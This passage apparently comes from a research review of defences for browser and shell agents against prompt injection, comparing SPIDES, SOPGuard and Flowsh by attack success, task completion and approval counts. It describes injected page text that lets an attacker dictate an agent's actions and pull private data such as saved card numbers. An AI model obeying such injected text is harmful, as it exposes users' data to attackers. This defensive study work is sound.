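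SPIDES applies this idea to browser agents. It relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages that other people wrote and to specify who may receive private data such as a saved card number. Ordinary software tracks the labels and hides untrusted text from the agent until the agent asks to see it. From then on, the agent needs approval before it acts on any site where the user may have an account.

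Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. To test the worst case, they let the attacker dictate the agent's actions in most of the attacks once the agent had read the injected text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded. SPIDES completed between 67 and 86 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

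Another system, SOPGuard, asks for approval only when data moves from one site to another, and it needed 0.22 approvals. But between 53 and 73 percent of attacks against it succeeded, so the number of approvals has to be judged together with the attack rate. When the researchers held both systems to the same security standard, SPIDES completed more tasks with up to eight approvals. SPIDES would still need website operators to add the labels and keep them accurate, and a wrong label could leave data unprotected.

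Better tracking can also make the remaining approval requests more useful. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks data for agents that type commands into a computer's shell instead of browsing. In 39 of 45 runs where an attack reached the model, the first approval request concerned the attack itself. Users answered 1.2 requests on average before a refusal stopped the attack, compared with 1.7 under a simpler form of tracking and about four in the most permissive sandbox. This could reduce the kind of fatigue that Anthropic's coding study suggested, although Yan's results are a reason to doubt that fewer requests alone make people more careful.
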